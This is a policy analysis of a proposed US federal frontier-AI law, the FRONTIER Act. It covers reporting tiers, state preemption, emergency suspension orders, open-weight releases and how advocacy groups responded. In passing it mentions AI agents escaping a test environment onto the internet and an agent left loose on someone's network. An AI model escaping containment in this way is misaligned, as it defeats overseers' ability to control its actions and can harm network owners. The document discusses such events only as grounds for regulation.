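- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. A licensed verification organisation must assess them continuously and report at least every six months.

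| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for the lowest tier | Above $50 million | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
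| How long states lose that power | Three years | No end date |

The bill improves on California's SB 53 most clearly in incident reporting. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" without requiring harm. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it seems to include agents that get out of a test and onto the internet. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July breach, and perhaps the message board that one of its teams noticed in May.

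The bill also addresses two weaknesses of state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum contents for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a bare outline. The Under Secretary would also license verifiers and could revoke their licences. But developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and a licensed verifier could be sued only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

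### Open-weight developers and people who modify models

The bill has no exemption for open weights and no general rule against publishing them. A developer that first offers a model as a hosted service and later releases the weights may have to publish a new report, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification.

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and ties coverage to large investments. That is true of the upper two tiers, but the lowest tier has no minimum revenue or spending. A non-profit that passed 10²⁶ operations would therefore be covered, although it would not have been in June. Its duties would be light, with no framework or audit required and a report consisting mostly of basic facts such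 as the model's languages and intended uses.

The five researchers who fine-tune an open model to summarise medical notes are probably outside the bill, since their own training uses far less than 10²⁶ operations. But the text counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so a hostile reader could argue that the researchers have "trained" a frontier model. A sentence saying that a developer counts only its own computing would remove the doubt.

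For a very large company such as Meta, the verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is unusual in frontier legislation and could help open releases, because their benefits to researchers and small firms would count. The company must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to follow them.

The Under Secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds but may not lower them. This addresses the civil-liberties concern that officials will gradually extend the rules to smaller developers. Safety advocates have reason to dislike it, because the thresholds can't fall as dangerous abilities come to require less compute and money. The preemption clause makes this problem worse because it protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. If a model trained with 10²⁵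 operations turned out to be good at attacking hospitals, neither the Act nor state law could require its developer to publish its tests for catastrophic risk.

### Why Public Knowledge changed its position

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that has long wanted a specialist regulator for digital platforms, opposed the June draft but supports the July bill. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the sponsor's account of this change. In June the group warned that states would lose even light-touch rules on AI transparency and evaluation, but offered to work on the text. The sponsors then narrowed preemption to catastrophic risk and left states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. Trahan's office says this answered the group's central concern.

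The July text still permanently bars states from requiring transparency and outside evaluation on catastrophic risk, but Public Knowledge won states the freedom to legislate on nearly everything else.

Nicholas Garcia, who wrote the group's analysis, gave a broader reason for supporting the bill. In the passages Trahan's office quotes, he argues that frontier AI needs binding rules instead of voluntary guardrails, and that the law should cover models during development, before deployment and once in wide use. The group already believed in regulators, so it did not have to change its principles to say this. Its endorsement is good evidence that a consumer group can accept catastrophic-risk law when the drafting protects its other causes, but much weaker evidence about groups that start from free speech or the freedom to publish code.

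EPIC, EFF, the Open Source Initiative, Mozilla and Hugging Face do not appear to have taken public positions on the bill. EPIC has opposed preemption, so it would probably object to Section 9(b), which limits state laws. EFF told Congress in June that companies should be able to release models without asking permission, so it would probably find the reports easier to accept than the emergency orders.

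Safety advocates were divided on the revised bill. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, liked that it left detailed standards to the verifiers instead of fixing them in law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* welcomed some of the changes but still objected to preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The bill does let anyone report an incident confidentially. The more serious gap is that an employee who does so could lose her job. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, though, because Section 9(b) covers what developers disclose, not how they treat their staff.

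### Floors, ceilings and the November revision

A federal ceiling stops states from going further than Congress, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state laws. In June, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) quoted a letter that asked for a "strong federal floor" that states could build on.

Illinois already requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit, much as the FRONTIER Act would. If Illinois instead required an audit every six months, by an auditor the state assigned, a federal ceiling would void the new rule. A federal floor would let it stand and would displace only weaker state laws, such as one that required an audit every three years. Some cases would be harder. If a state assigned the auditor but required a report only every two years, a judge would have to decide whether the rule was stricter or weaker than the federal one.

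The July bill sets a ceiling on state regulation in the three areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, issued that month, names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of statute this limit targets. Nothing in the bill lifts the ceiling if courts strike down the federal duties. If a company persuaded judges that the federal reports were compelled speech, the states might still be unable to require their own.

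Openness groups and EPIC have different interests in preemption. A company with a hosted service can try to treat customers in one state differently, but someone who publishes weights cannot control where people download them. The strictest state therefore effectively sets the rule for the whole country, so an open-source developer might prefer a federal ceiling. The July text offers less of a ceiling than it seems to. It would stop states from making developers obtain an outside certificate before release, but a direct ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk", like the one in SB 1047, does not clearly fall within the three areas. The June draft would probably have blocked such a ban for three years.

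Trahan has since moved towards making the federal law a minimum standard. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that her revised bill would let more protective state laws stand, according to a new section-by-section summary dated 19 November. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, add that the bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

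This could win over critics of preemption but lose the Republican support that made the bill notable. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's strict frontier bill, which then died in the state Senate. H.R. 9925 will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough for the House to pass a federal floor but well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

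### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a similar power. Civil libertarians care most about whether the trigger is clear, whether a court can review the order, and whether the order ends.

The trigger clearly defines the kind of harm but is vague about how close it has to be. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so a model that might help with a cyberattack some day could count as a present risk even if nobody was planning one. For a first, provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment.

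Court review is the weakest part. A provisional order can last 45 days, and no court may review it until the Secretary has issued a final order. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints decides it and may take 30 days. If the provisional order lapses and the Secretary never issues a final one, a judge may never consider whether it was justified. A suspension as long as the 18-day controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 could begin and end before any ordinary review.

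The bill makes an exception for claims that Section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. That exception may not help a company that claims the Secretary used a valid power to punish it for speaking. Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon on such a claim 17 days after suing. Congress should say plainly that courts can hear retaliation claims from the first day.

The time limits are better. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new written finding. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed and tell Congress about each order within three days. The Secretary must also publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones.

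Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a stricter rule. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the department's power, but the rule is sound on civil-liberties grounds. Its drawback is that an agent could remain loose on somebody's network while the department waits for a ruling. Congress could let Commerce halt a model for a few days on its own and require a judge's approval for anything longer, since federal courts already handle urgent requests for restraining orders within days.

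Section 8 does offer civil libertarians something valuable. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could sue over an order issued outside that process. But the words "on the ground" limit Section 8 to orders that cite that risk. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable cited foreign military intelligence instead, and a future Secretary could do the same.

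The orders also cover modified copies of a model, including fine-tuned ones, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. The five researchers, working independently on a copy they had already downloaded, would probably be free to continue. A platform such as Hugging Face would be at greater risk if it kept distributing the weights for the developer, so it would have good reason to want a definition of "in concert". Fines can reach $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

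### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a different bargain, in which AI developers would get antitrust protection in exchange for releasing open-weight models on a schedule. The protection would be valuable to developers because pacing agreements carry antitrust risk. The 2015 cybersecurity law is a partial precedent.

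Safety advocates would gain legal protection for a pacing agreement but would have to accept permanent releases of model weights on dates Congress had set before anyone tested the models. Openness advocates would get a dependable supply of American weights. In return, they would accept that laboratories may withhold their newest models and that a few large companies may coordinate in ways the law now forbids. The companies would give up some income from older models.

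How much either side gives up depends on the delay. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so weights published a year after launch would usually add little danger. They would also be behind the best Chinese open models, so few developers would want them. Weights published after three months would be far more useful, but would often make new dangerous abilities publicly available. An exception for models that fail safety tests would help, provided the companies did not run the tests themselves. If they did, they could use the exception to avoid releasing any useful weights. The antitrust protection would also need limits. For example, it could cover shared safety findings and independently verified pauses, but not prices or the terms offered to customers.

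None of the main openness, digital-rights or safety groups appears to have answered the proposal publicly.
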